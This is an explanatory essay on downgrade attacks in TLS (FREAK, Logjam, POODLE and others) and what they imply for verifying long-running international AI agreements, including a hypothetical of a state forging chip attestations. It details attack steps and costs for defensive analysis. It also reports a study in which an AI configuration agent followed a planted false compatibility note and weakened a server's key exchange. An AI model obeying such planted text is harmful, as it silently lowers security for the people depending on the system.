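# Downgrade and version-negotiation attacks in long-lived verification regimes

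## What a downgrade attack is and why a long agreement invites one

A downgrade attack makes a system use a weaker option than it otherwise would. The term comes from computer security. Two programs that communicate over a network often support several versions of the same protocol (the rules for the exchange), and they have to agree on one before they start. Designers keep the old versions so that old equipment still works. An attacker who can get the programs to choose an old version with a known flaw doesn't need to break the new one. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic, has had this problem since its earliest versions in the 1990s.

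States that agreed to limit or monitor AI for ten years or more would face the same problem. They would have to replace their methods of checking each other during that time, and an old method and a new one would be in use together for years at a time. A state that had learned to defeat the old method would have a strong incentive to steer inspections toward it.

No agreement of this kind exists yet. ABC News, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), reported in September that the United States and China will open a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which falls far short of inspections. Researchers have proposed more extensive agreements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the two countries lead a group of states that caps the size of AI training runs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*,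 considers a narrower agreement that requires both countries to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare tamper-evident records of chip use with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site when the evidence suggests a breach.

In a version of Daley's case set in year seven, each covered chip sends the secretariat a signed report on the software it is running. The original report format dates from year two. In year four researchers found a way to copy the secret keys out of the chips of that time, and in year five the secretariat introduced a new format, for newer chips, that fixes this flaw. The secretariat now asks a large data centre for reports in the new format. The operator's chips are new, but it replies that they support only the old format. The secretariat accepts this because many honest sites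 still run old chips. The operator's government then writes the reports itself and signs them with keys it took from old chips, so every signature checks out.

The secretariat is the verifier, the body that checks a claim, and the operator and its government are the inspected party. The request and the reply form a negotiation, the opening exchange in which the parties settle on a mode. A mode is the full combination of version, algorithms and parameters that a run of a protocol uses. In this case it is the year-two format, with its signature algorithm and key length. That format is also a legacy option, an old format that the verifier still accepts for compatibility. When the preferred mode failed, the secretariat's fallback was to take the older reports, though it could have sent inspectors instead. A floor is the weakest mode a verifier will accept, fixed before any negotiation, and the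 secretariat's floor was still the year-two format.

From its offices, the secretariat cannot tell an honest site with old chips from a dishonest site with new ones. Much of the difficulty discussed below comes from this.

### What AI verification would check

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and if the function is sound, nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key attaches to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign any message. A key exchange lets two parties agree on a shared secret by sending each other only unencrypted messages, and they then use that secret to encrypt the rest of the conversation.

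Attestation combines the first two. A device signs a statement of which hardware and software it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Blackwell chips. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a chain of signatures leads back to the manufacturer, so a remote party can check the software before trusting the machine. *RFC 9334*, the internet engineers' reference architecture for attestation, distinguishes the device that produces the evidence, the verifier that appraises it and the party that relies on the result. In a treaty, the secretariat would probably be both the verifier and the relying party.

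Attestation is one check among several. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and listed the verification methods each would use. Seven of the eight would use on-site inspectors, four would use verification built into the chip, four would use cryptographic proof of training, and three would re-run declared workloads.

Re-running depends on the operator's log of what its chips did, which the verifier uses to repeat selected parts of a declared training run and see whether the results match. The main drawback, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is that the verifier needs access to code that a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Cryptographic commitments ease this somewhat. At the time of training, the operator hands over a fingerprint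 of its data and code, but not the contents. It later reveals the contents inside a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected, where the fingerprint is used to confirm that nothing has changed and a program tests the material against the rules. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes two sources for these fingerprints: security features already present on some leading chips, or new hardware in the data centre's network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes the network approach and aims to record all traffic into and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust.

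Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organize such checks into six layers: chip features, network taps (among them flexHEG, a proposed secure processor beside the AI chip), sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They intend each full layer to be enough on its own. That redundancy would make a downgrade less effective, since a forged attestation would still have to match the power readings. But they expect that states could get around the chip, network and sensor layers until research advances a good deal, so the planned redundancy is not yet in place.

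### Why the parts wear out

People keep finding flaws in attestation hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. They could then pass NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads with no protection. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors. Two other attacks on the same class of hardware had come out only weeks before TEE.fail was first announced, according to The Hacker News (2025), and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) has since reported the extraction of a root secret from one generation of AMD processors. Intel and AMD consider attacks like TEE.fail out of scope because they expect customers to choose a data centre operator they trust. A treaty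 verifier can't do that, because the operator is the party under suspicion and has the machines in its own building for years.

Algorithms also become less secure over time. TLS 1.1, published in 2006, required the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 in the step that protects the opening exchange. By 2016 researchers had described an attack that hides a downgrade by exploiting collisions in those functions, where different inputs produce the same hash. Implementations that followed the standard exactly were exposed. A ten-year agreement that wrote its algorithms into the treaty text would run the same risk.

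Slow hardware turnover is a separate problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that the ones treaties need most, such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and four more years to deploy them widely. If work began on the day of signature, the new chips would become common five and a half to eight years later. Until then, the verifier must deal with a mix of old and new chips, and the operator's excuse in year seven will often be true. Harack and colleagues estimate that off-chip devices could arrive much sooner, perhaps after several months of focused effort. Engineers could fit some of these devices to existing chips.

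In a long agreement, inspectors' instructions become outdated at least as fast as the chips do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If dangerous training comes to need less computation, a site list drawn up in year one will omit places that matter by year eight. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by using more computation when answering, with no new training run to declare. The agreement would have to change what it monitors as well as the instruments it uses.

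Engineers usually deal with ageing algorithms through cryptographic agility, which means designing a system so that its algorithms can change without a proportional amount of rebuilding. *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (2026) explains that in network protocols, this typically means the parties negotiate which algorithms to use. Downgrade attacks exploit that negotiation. An agreement would decay without a way to change its methods, so it needs one and has to defend the changeover.

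### How the known attacks work

*What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) provides the fullest taxonomy of downgrade attacks on the internet, drawing on fifteen published attacks on TLS and on protocols that use it. It classifies attacks by what the attacker weakens, the vulnerability exploited, the method used and the damage done.

| Question | Answers in the taxonomy | The data centre in year seven |
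|---|---|---|
| What is downgraded? | An algorithm, a version, or a whole protective layer | The version of the report format |
| Through which vulnerability? | A faulty implementation, a flawed design, or misplaced trust in the surrounding system | Design: the rules accept the operator's word about its chips |
| By which method? | Changing, dropping or injecting messages on the line | None of these: the operator sends a false message of its own |
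| With what damage? | Broken security, or security weakened but not yet broken | Broken: the government can forge any report |

In SSL 2.0, a forerunner of TLS, an attacker on the line could edit the list of algorithms that the two ends sent each other until only the weakest remained, and neither end would notice. SSL 3.0 added a check at the end of the opening exchange, in which both sides confirm that they have seen the same messages. Attackers could get around this by editing the version number instead, because a server that still supported SSL 2.0 would drop back to that version, which had no such check. Similarly, in year seven, the safeguards of the new report format would not protect a report in the old one.

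FREAK and Logjam get servers to use weak keys left over from export rules, and POODLE makes a connection fail so that the browser retries with an older protocol version. The crudest variant targets email. Many mail servers request encryption with an unencrypted command and continue unprotected if the request fails, and one survey of the internet found evidence of corrupted commands affecting more than 41,000 mail servers. DROWN may be the most instructive attack for a treaty. It could compromise a server with a strong key and a modern protocol if the owner had installed the same key on a second server that supported SSL 2.0. A verifier that let old and new chips share signing keys would repeat that mistake.

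Alashwali and Rasmussen class thirteen of the fifteen attacks as ending in broken security, some of them on worst-case assumptions because nobody had built a working attack. The other two leave the victim with a merely less preferred mode. The fifteen are notable published attacks, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often a legacy option is harmless. It does suggest that attackers who force a legacy option usually have a way to break it.

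### Three kinds of attacker

The taxonomy assumes an outsider on the line between two honest parties. Both parties would prefer the strong mode, and the attacker tries to stop them from finding out that they both support it. Card payments have the same weakness. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on them, describes one in which a criminal alters an unprotected identifier so that the shop's terminal treats a Maestro card as a Mastercard, which enables an attack that bypasses the PIN. The natural defence is transcript authentication, in which the parties sign or otherwise authenticate the whole opening exchange so that they can detect any change to it. An AI agreement would need this too, since a third state might want two rivals' inspections to fail.

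Signing the exchange does not protect against an inspected party that lies about what it supports. The operator in year seven sent the message it meant to send, so a signature would only prove that the lie arrived unaltered. The lie can be simple. In *Nothing Breaks* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent that configures servers a document with a false compatibility note. The note stated that a newer key exchange, designed to withstand quantum computers, was causing failures with older clients, and it recommended an older setting until someone fixed the problem. It did not mention security. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, chose the weaker setting in all 40 trials. A human official with a backlog of sites might check more carefully, but the excuse works for the same reason in both cases, because it is so often true.

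To catch this kind of lie, the verifier needs facts from outside the negotiation. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. If the registry also recorded each chip's model and date of manufacture, the secretariat could check whether the operator's claim was possible, and an inspector could open a few racks to confirm the entry.

A party can block or delay an upgrade without lying, by sitting on the committee that approves new methods and repeatedly finding reasons to wait. Everyone can see that the old format is weak and that the agreement still permits it, so there is nothing to detect. Daley gives a precedent from the debate over a nuclear test ban. A state could in principle muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of the ban made the assumptions most favourable to the evader and treated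 any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Daley expects AI agreements to meet "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Those opponents wanted to prevent a treaty rather than freeze one, but a party could easily use the same tactic to block an upgrade.

Some of the objections will be sound. Daley stresses that a better monitoring method can also be a better spying method, and a state with nothing to hide about its training runs may still refuse a report format that reveals its military computing capacity. Refusal is therefore poor evidence of cheating. The government could have avoided lying about its chips in year seven just by asking, every year from year four, for one more round of tests on the new format while the old reports stayed valid.

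## FREAK and Logjam: weak keys left over from export rules

In the year-seven example, the secretariat keeps accepting the old report format because some honest sites still need it. Web servers accepted 512-bit keys from the 1990s for much the same reason, and many still did in 2015, when almost no client needed them. That year researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that made up-to-date browsers use these keys without detecting the downgrade.

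### How the weak keys outlived the rules

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong cryptography, so SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included a weaker setting for browsers and servers sold abroad. Alashwali and Rasmussen define this export-grade cryptography as keys of at most 512 bits for public-key operations and at most 40 bits for encrypting traffic. According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the 2015 paper by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues that introduced Logjam, the aim was a key that only the US National Security Agency (NSA) could break.

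The NSA's advantage was short-lived. An RSA public key, the most common kind at the time, contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. In 1999 researchers factored a 512-bit product in seven months and predicted that keys of that length would be unsafe within three years. The US government relaxed its export rules in 2000. By 2015, factoring a 512-bit product took a few hours on rented computers.

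The weak setting stayed in the software anyway. Removing it might have cut off some old clients, and keeping it seemed harmless because modern browsers neither offered nor accepted export-grade cipher suites (named combinations of algorithms). The 512-bit number that most servers used for export-grade Diffie–Hellman, the other common key exchange, first shipped with the Apache web server in 2005, five years after the rules had changed.

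An AI agreement could create the same kind of leftover. Suppose the parties let military sites protect secrets by filing a less detailed report for the first three years. Unless the treaty text ended that permission on a fixed date, the secretariat's software would probably still accept the less detailed reports in year eight.

### FREAK: a key the browser had not asked for

Karthikeyan Bhargavan of INRIA, the French computer science institute, found FREAK with colleagues who were building a formally verified version of TLS. They sent existing TLS programs handshakes in which messages were missing, repeated or out of place, to see which ones continued anyway.

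In an ordinary RSA key exchange, the browser makes up a secret and encrypts it with the server's long-term public key. It takes that key from the server's certificate, a signed document that ties the key to the website's name. In the export-grade version, the server also sends a temporary 512-bit key, signed with its long-term key, and the browser encrypts the secret with the temporary key instead. An attacker on the line can exploit this difference.

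1. The browser sends its offer, a random number and a list of strong cipher suites. The attacker replaces the list with a single export-grade RSA suite.
2. The server still supports that suite, so it agrees. The attacker edits the reply to name ordinary RSA, which is what the browser expects to see.
3. The server sends its certificate and then the temporary 512-bit key. The attacker forwards both unchanged.
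4. No temporary key should arrive in an ordinary RSA exchange, so the browser ought to stop here. A browser with the bug accepts the weak key and encrypts the secret with it.
5. The attacker factors the weak key, decrypts the secret and derives all the keys for the session.
6. The browser waits for a final check that both sides saw the same messages. The attacker forges it, and can then read and alter everything the browser sends or receives.

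The attack fails without the bug in step 4. The CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) describes programs that accepted export-grade RSA keys they had not requested, and classifies the flaw as an algorithm downgrade. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who tracked the attack from the University of Michigan, listed Internet Explorer, Safari, Opera on the Mac, the standard Android browser and some versions of Chrome as vulnerable. Even a browser without the bug could be at risk if the user's antivirus program had it and intercepted the browser's connections.

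The attacker could factor the key before intercepting a connection, so the browser didn't have to wait hours for a reply. Generating RSA keys is slow, so many servers made one temporary key at startup and kept it until they restarted, often days later. An attacker could connect to the server, collect the key, factor it and then intercept other people's connections. Adrian and colleagues put the factoring time at about eight days on a single 36-core machine, or three hours on 1,800 rented cores. Other researchers later cut this to under four hours and $75, with software that a non-expert could run.

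On 3 March 2015, the day FREAK was announced, Durumeric and colleagues at the University of Michigan found that 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted an export-grade RSA suite. Among HTTPS sites in the million most popular domains, the figure was 9.6%. A week later, their list of popular sites still at risk included those of the US Senate, MIT and the University of Michigan.

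### Logjam: a signature that left out the cipher suite

Browser makers could stop FREAK by fixing the bug, but Logjam exploits a flaw in the TLS standard, so it works even against a browser that follows the standard exactly.

Logjam attacks the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The server chooses a large prime p and a number g, picks a secret exponent b, and sends g^b mod p, the remainder when g^b is divided by p. The browser picks its own secret exponent a and sends g^a mod p. Both can then calculate their shared secret, g^(ab) mod p. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 7 and b = 3, the browser sends 17, the server sends 10, and both calculate 14. An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 but needs one of the exponents to calculate the secret. Finding an exponent from the public values means computing a discrete logarithm, which is trivial for p = 23 but, as far as is publicly known, infeasible for a well-chosen 2,048-bit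 prime.

TLS had a normal version of the Diffie-Hellman exchange, called DHE, and an export-grade version limited to 512-bit primes. Messages in both versions have the same layout. As in FREAK, the attacker changes the browser's offer to the export-grade suite and changes the server's answer back to normal DHE. The server then sends its 512-bit prime in a signed message. The signature covers p, g, g^b and the random numbers from both sides, but not the name of the cipher suite.

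The browser therefore receives fresh values with a valid signature from the right server, and treats them as the server's choice of ordinary DHE parameters. It replies with g^a and computes the shared secret. The attacker computes b from g^b, uses it to get the same secret, and forges the final check. If the server had also signed the name of the suite, the browser would have detected the export suite and stopped the handshake.

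Researchers knew about this gap before 2015. Bruce Schneier and David Wagner had pointed out a related weakness in SSL 3.0, where an attacker makes the two sides disagree about which key exchange they are using, and other researchers later found a variant in TLS. Protocol designers left the signature unchanged through TLS 1.2.

Attestation reports could have the same gap. If two report formats share a layout and the chip signs the measurements without the format's version number, someone who intercepts the connection can present an old-format report as a new one. Adding the version number to the signed data takes almost no extra work and would stop a third state that tampers with the connection, but not a government that holds the chip's signing key.

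Time was a bigger obstacle for Logjam than for FREAK, since most servers choose a new secret exponent b for each export-grade connection and the attacker has to find it while the browser waits. Adrian and colleagues needed a median of 70 seconds to find b. Most browsers they tested gave up after about a minute, but Firefox would wait indefinitely if the attacker kept sending it harmless warning messages. Command-line programs such as git often run unattended and set long time limits or none. The attacker could also target a background request, so that the page appeared to load normally.

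### One large computation, many cheap breaks

Solving a problem of this size in seventy seconds was possible only because so many servers used the same primes. Most of the computation in the number field sieve, the best known method for discrete logarithms, depends only on the prime p. That computation produces a database, about 2.5 gigabytes in this case, from which the attacker can quickly find the exponent in any exchange that uses p.

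If the work on p takes C operations and each connection afterwards takes c, then breaking n connections takes C + nc operations, an average of C/n + c per connection. As n grows, this average falls toward c.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports measurements that give values for both C and c. For one 512-bit prime, choosing a suitable polynomial took 7,600 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour), collecting relations between numbers took 21,400, and solving the resulting system of equations took 60,000. C was therefore about 89,000 core-hours, spread over a week. The 70-second step ran on a 36-core server, so c was at most 0.7 core-hours.

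| Connections broken (n) | Share of the precomputation, C/n | Cost per connection, C/n + c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89,000 core-hours | 89,000 core-hours |
| 100 | 890 | 891 |
| 10,000 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| 564,000 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

The last row covers one connection to each server that had a trusted certificate and used Apache's built-in 512-bit prime. Spread over that many connections, the week of precomputation makes up less than a fifth of the computing time per break.

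In the March 2015 scans by Adrian and colleagues, 8.4% of popular HTTPS sites supported export-grade Diffie–Hellman. Of these, 82% used the Apache prime, another 10% used the default from mod_ssl, an Apache add-on, and the remaining 8% used 463 different primes. A week of computation on each of the two common primes thus exposed nearly 8% of popular HTTPS sites. Among mail servers, 14.8% supported the export-grade version.

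FREAK requires the attacker to factor each RSA key separately, with no work carried over to the next. Going by the three-hour run on 1,800 cores, each key takes roughly 5,400 core-hours. An attacker who wants one connection to each of many servers would therefore need less computation with Logjam from the seventeenth server on. Against a single busy server, FREAK is the better choice, since factoring one key lets the attacker break every vulnerable browser's connection until the server restarts.

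Some servers shared RSA keys that should have been unique. The Register's *Pub O'clock probe finds thousands of repeated 512-bit RSA keys* (2015) describes a scan by four researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, two weeks after FREAK was disclosed. About 2.2 million of the 22.7 million TLS hosts they reached still offered export-grade RSA keys, and 28,000 of those hosts used the same key. Factoring that key would cost $75, or about a quarter of a cent per host.

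Shared primes also make larger keys worth attacking. Many VPN and remote-login servers use one particular 1,024-bit prime, published in 1998. An attacker who did enough computation on it could passively read traffic to 66% of the VPN servers and 26% of the remote-login servers in the 2015 scans, without a downgrade. The researchers first estimated that the hardware for a one-year precomputation would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An updated version of the paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), lowers that to about $13 million but warns that such estimates can easily be off by a factor of ten. Better software had also shortened the 512-bit precomputation from a week to two days. Leaked NSA documents describe large-scale decryption of VPN traffic in a way that fits such an attack, though they don't rule out other explanations.

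For a government, $13 million is a small price to get past ten years of inspections. The formula also applies to attacks on hardware, where C is the cost of the research needed to extract keys from one model of chip and c is the cost of repeating the procedure on another chip of that model. Giving every chip its own key, which is good practice, keeps c from falling to zero but doesn't change C. The state in the year-seven example might need very few chips. Unless the secretariat checks which chip each key belongs to, keys from a handful of old chips could be used to sign reports for a whole data centre.

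Each site could generate its own parameters, so that no single computation covers them all. Adrian and colleagues suggest this for servers that can't move beyond 1,024 bits, but they caution that someone who constructs a prime can give it a hidden weakness that is very hard for others to detect. This is a minor worry for a shop's web server, because its owner wants the encryption to work. An inspected party may want it to fail, so a verifier would have to choose the parameters itself or insist on a generation method it can check.

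### Why the final check failed

In the final check that SSL 3.0 introduced, each side computes a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key, over all the messages it sent and received. In Logjam, the browser's record of these messages showed ordinary DHE, while the server's showed the export-grade version. The server's code therefore would not have matched, and the browser would have broken off the connection.

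The attacker replaces the server's code with one computed from the browser's record of the handshake. It can do this because the key for the code comes from the shared secret, which the attacker has just recovered. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016), which formally defines downgrade resilience, describes this as TLS's general pattern, in which the two sides negotiate without protection, derive a secret, and use it to authenticate the negotiation afterwards. The check therefore exposes tampering only if the attacker cannot break the mode that the two sides negotiated.

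The server signed the weak parameters with its long-term key, which was typically 2,048 bits and far too strong for anyone to break. The designers could have made the same signature cover the choice of cipher suite, but they did not.

Some browsers had an option called False Start, which saved time by sending the first request, often with a login cookie, before the server's final message arrived and could be checked. An attacker could then record the exchange and break it later, with no 70-second deadline. Browser makers had restricted False Start to cipher suites they considered strong, but Bhargavan and colleagues point out that the restriction was based on the suite's name and ignored the key's length. A Logjam connection could therefore qualify, because it used a weak key under the name of a strong suite.

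In the year-seven example, the secretariat might ask the operator for a signed statement that its chips support only the old format. If the chips sign that statement with their old-format keys, the government can forge it as easily as it forges the reports. A registry of each chip's model and date would be better evidence if the manufacturer signs the entries with a key that has never been stored on any chip.

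### The repairs, and how much remains

The advice to server owners was to switch off the export-grade suites, and many did so quickly. After the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues found that the share of trusted servers open to FREAK had dropped from 36.7% to 6.5%, but among the most popular domains it had dropped only from 9.6% to 8.5%. They don't explain the difference, but such a large, fast drop suggests that a few large hosting companies each reconfigured many servers, while sites that ran their own were slower.

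A minimum key size has to apply to the key itself, because switching off export suites by name would have missed some servers. Adrian and colleagues found 2,631 trusted servers that used primes of 512 bits or fewer in non-export Diffie–Hellman. The FBI's public website used such a prime until April 2015, and the researchers decrypted their own test connections to it just by listening.

Before Logjam, Internet Explorer, Chrome, Firefox and Opera all accepted primes as short as 512 bits, and Safari accepted 16-bit primes, which a laptop could break instantly. After the researchers warned browser makers, Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome began moving to a minimum of 1,024 bits. The researchers believed that a state could break 1,024-bit primes and wanted the minimum raised to 2,048 bits once servers were ready. Of the popular sites that supported ordinary Diffie–Hellman, 84% used 1,024 bits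 or fewer, so a higher minimum would have ruled out most of them. Chrome later dropped ordinary Diffie–Hellman in favour of a version based on elliptic curves, which gives an attacker much less benefit from precomputation.

A handful of companies could raise the minimum security standard for nearly everyone on the web without the server owners' permission. A treaty secretariat may well need its members' consent to raise its own minimum standard, including that of a member that benefits from the weaker one.

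The protocol itself took longer to repair. Adrian and colleagues expected TLS 1.3, then in draft, to fix the flaw that Logjam exploited. By its tenth draft, TLS 1.3 required the server to sign the record of the handshake. This protects only connections that use TLS 1.3, and the same draft still let an attacker force the client and server back to an earlier version.

The scans above are more than ten years old, and there is little recent evidence. Shadowserver's *SSL FREAK Report*, part of a service that warns network owners about insecure machines, lists individual devices that still allow export-grade ciphers but gives no overall count. It rates the problem as low severity. That rating is reasonable for the web, because an attacker also needs a browser that accepts the weak key, and browser makers fixed theirs in 2015. This protection is lost if the party at the other end wants the weak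 key to work, as a cheating state would.

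## POODLE: a failed connection that leads to an older version

In FREAK and Logjam, the attacker edits the opening messages of a connection and then forges the final check to hide the edits. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) described an easier way to reach a weak mode. The attacker blocks the connection a few times, and the browser proposes an older version by itself. The three Google researchers named the attack Padding Oracle On Downgraded Legacy Encryption, or POODLE.

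### How a failure became a downgrade

To settle on a TLS version, the browser names the highest version it supports, the server answers with the highest one they share, and the final check covers both messages. In 2014 many browsers also had a fallback procedure, which Möller and colleagues call the "downgrade dance". If a connection that offered TLS 1.2 failed for any reason, the browser retried with successively older versions until one worked. The oldest version it would try was SSL 3.0. According to Google's announcement of the attack, *This POODLE bites* (Möller, 2014), SSL 3.0 was nearly 18 years old and nearly all browsers still supported it.

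Anyone who controlled part of the network, such as the owner of a rogue Wi-Fi hotspot, could drop every connection attempt until the browser offered only SSL 3.0, which a server that still supported it would accept. The final check passed because nobody had altered a message in that last connection. Transcript authentication covers only a single exchange, and each attempt was a separate exchange, so the record of the last one did not include the earlier failures.

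An inspected party can cause such failures more easily than an outsider, because it controls its own power supply and network. If the secretariat in the year-seven example had routinely accepted an old report after several failed attempts at a new one, the operator could have used a faulty cable to get the old report accepted without having to lie.

### One byte in about 256 requests

Once the connection uses SSL 3.0, the attacker can exploit how that version pads the last block of data. Its main ciphers encrypt data in blocks, which are 16 bytes long in this example. The sender appends an authentication code to the message, then adds padding to complete the final block. The last byte of the padding gives the number of padding bytes before it. If the message and code already end on a block boundary, the sender adds a whole block of padding, made up of 15 arbitrary bytes and a final byte with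 the value 15. The authentication code covers the message but not the padding, so the server may not notice if someone has replaced that block.

To decrypt block number i, the server applies the cipher's decryption function D to the encrypted block C_i and combines the result with the previous encrypted block:

P_i = D(C_i) ⊕ C_(i−1)

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. XORing a number with the same value twice restores the original.

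The attacker wants the victim's login cookie, a secret string that the browser sends with every request to a site where the victim has logged in.

1. The victim opens a web page that contains the attacker's script. The script makes the browser send requests to the target site. It cannot read the cookie, but it can choose the length of the text before and after it.
2. The script picks lengths that make the padding fill the whole last block, C_n, and put the first unknown byte of the cookie at the end of an earlier block, C_i.
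3. On the network, the attacker replaces C_n with a copy of C_i and sends the request on to the server.
4. The server decrypts the last block as D(C_i) ⊕ C_(n−1). If the final byte happens to be 15, the server discards the block as padding, finds the message and its code intact, and accepts the request. With any other value it removes the wrong number of bytes, and the code almost certainly fails to match.
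5. When the server accepts, the attacker knows that the final byte of D(C_i) ⊕ C_(n−1) is 15. The final byte of P_i is therefore 15 ⊕ C_(n−1) ⊕ C_(i−1), using the final byte of each encrypted block. The attacker has seen both of these.

If those two bytes are 167 and 203, for instance, the result is 99, which is the code for the letter c.

A byte has 256 possible values and the encrypted data differs each time, so each attempt has a 1 in 256 chance of success, and recovering a byte takes 256 requests on average. The attacker has a 63% chance of recovering it within 256 requests and a 98% chance within 1,000. The script then makes the text before the cookie one character shorter and the text after it one character longer, which moves the next byte into position. A 16-character cookie takes about 4,100 requests on average, and the browser sends them all in the background.

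Möller and colleagues found no reasonable workaround. The only other cipher in SSL 3.0, RC4, gradually leaks any secret that the browser sends over many connections. They concluded that SSL 3.0 had no secure cipher suites left, so changing ciphers would not help and the minimum accepted version had to be newer than SSL 3.0.

### Why browsers retried

Browsers retried because many servers closed the connection when offered a newer version, a fault known as version intolerance. A server that supports only TLS 1.0 should instead respond to an offer of TLS 1.2 by proposing TLS 1.0.

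Cloudflare's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* lists the options that browser makers had. They could switch on TLS 1.2 and let some websites stop working, but users expect websites to keep working after an update. They could wait for owners to repair their servers, but TLS 1.2 had been out for a year and the servers were still broken. Most browsers took the third option and retried failed connections with an older version. A browser can't tell a faulty server from an attacker imitating one, but Cloudflare points out that this didn't seem like a big problem at the time because nobody had published a severe flaw in SSL 3.0.

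The browser makers' reasoning was sound as long as SSL 3.0 remained secure. But the practice of retrying with older versions had no end date, and no rule required anyone to reconsider it when the evidence changed. A secretariat could easily make the same mistake with a report format that nobody has broken yet.

The faulty servers lasted so long because their owners had no reason to suspect a fault until a new version appeared. A server that rejects unknown versions still works with every browser that sends only known ones. Nick Sullivan, then Cloudflare's head of cryptography, partly blamed the design of TLS. "Implementers implement to the reality of the protocol," he wrote in a post quoted by Security Boulevard's *You Can Now Help Identify Middleboxes Holding Back TLS 1.3 Adoption* (2017).

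### Three repairs

Chrome and Google's own servers had supported a defence since February 2014, eight months before POODLE was announced. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standards, adopted it as RFC 7507, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015). A browser that retries with an older version adds a special code to its list of cipher suites. The code doesn't correspond to any cipher, so an old server skips it and connects as usual. If an updated server supports a higher version than the one offered, the retry was unnecessary, and the server ends the connection with an alert. The attacker can't remove the code without failing the handshake's final check, and POODLE, unlike Logjam, doesn't yield the key needed to forge that check. Blocking the alert only causes another failed connection.

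This repair assumes that both ends are honest and have the update. Its designers, Moeller and Langley, also allow browser makers to omit the signal when a new version has just come out and compatibility problems are likely. An attacker can then still force a downgrade from the new version to the one before it.

Large sites need to manage the changeover carefully because many machines may serve one site. If only half of them have been updated, a browser that fails on an old machine may retry, reach an updated machine and have its retry refused, with no attacker involved. RFC 7507 therefore recommends installing the new software everywhere with the new version switched off, then switching it on once the last intolerant machine is gone. A data centre with a mix of old and new chips would need a similar sequence.

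In TLS 1.3, which the IETF published as RFC 8446, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018), the server gives the warning. The server sends a 32-byte random number in every opening exchange. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 negotiates TLS 1.2, it replaces the last eight bytes with "DOWNGRD" followed by the number 1. If it negotiates an older version, the final number is 0. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 must end the connection if it finds either value. An older server would produce one of them by chance about once in nine quintillion connections.

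The marker relies on the same signature that failed to prevent Logjam, which omits the cipher suite but covers the random numbers. The designers couldn't change what millions of older programs signed, so they put the marker in a field those programs already signed. This works only when the server signs something during the key exchange. The server signs nothing in ordinary RSA key exchange, so an attacker who can break the exchange can remove the marker. Alashwali and Rasmussen report that, without the marker, dropped connections could cause a fallback from the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 to TLS 1.2.

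New AI chips could sign a similar marker into any old-format report they produce. The secretariat would then catch an operator that asked new chips for old reports. But the government in the year-seven example forges its reports, so it could leave the marker out.

RFC 7568 prohibited SSL 3.0 in 2015. RFC 8996, *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021), prohibited the next two versions and explicitly forbade falling back to them. A ban gives an attacker no signal to suppress, and it works even if the other end is dishonest, provided that the party doing the checking enforces it. However, honest owners of old equipment lose their connections. Moriarty and Farrell acknowledge this and leave each organisation to weigh the lost connections against the risk when deciding how quickly to comply.

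The IETF took 16 years to prohibit SSL 3.0 after its successor, TLS 1.0, appeared in 1999, and 13 years to prohibit TLS 1.0 and 1.1 after TLS 1.2 appeared in 2008. At that pace, a ten-year agreement would expire before it retired an outdated version. Browser makers acted much faster once they had seen a working attack. Firefox turned off SSL 3.0 in December 2014, and Chrome did so in January 2015.

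Removing a version also doesn't fix the same flaw in later versions. In December 2014 researchers reported that some TLS servers skipped a padding check required by the TLS standard. POODLE worked against these servers without any downgrade, and they made up about 10% of the total, according to one survey.

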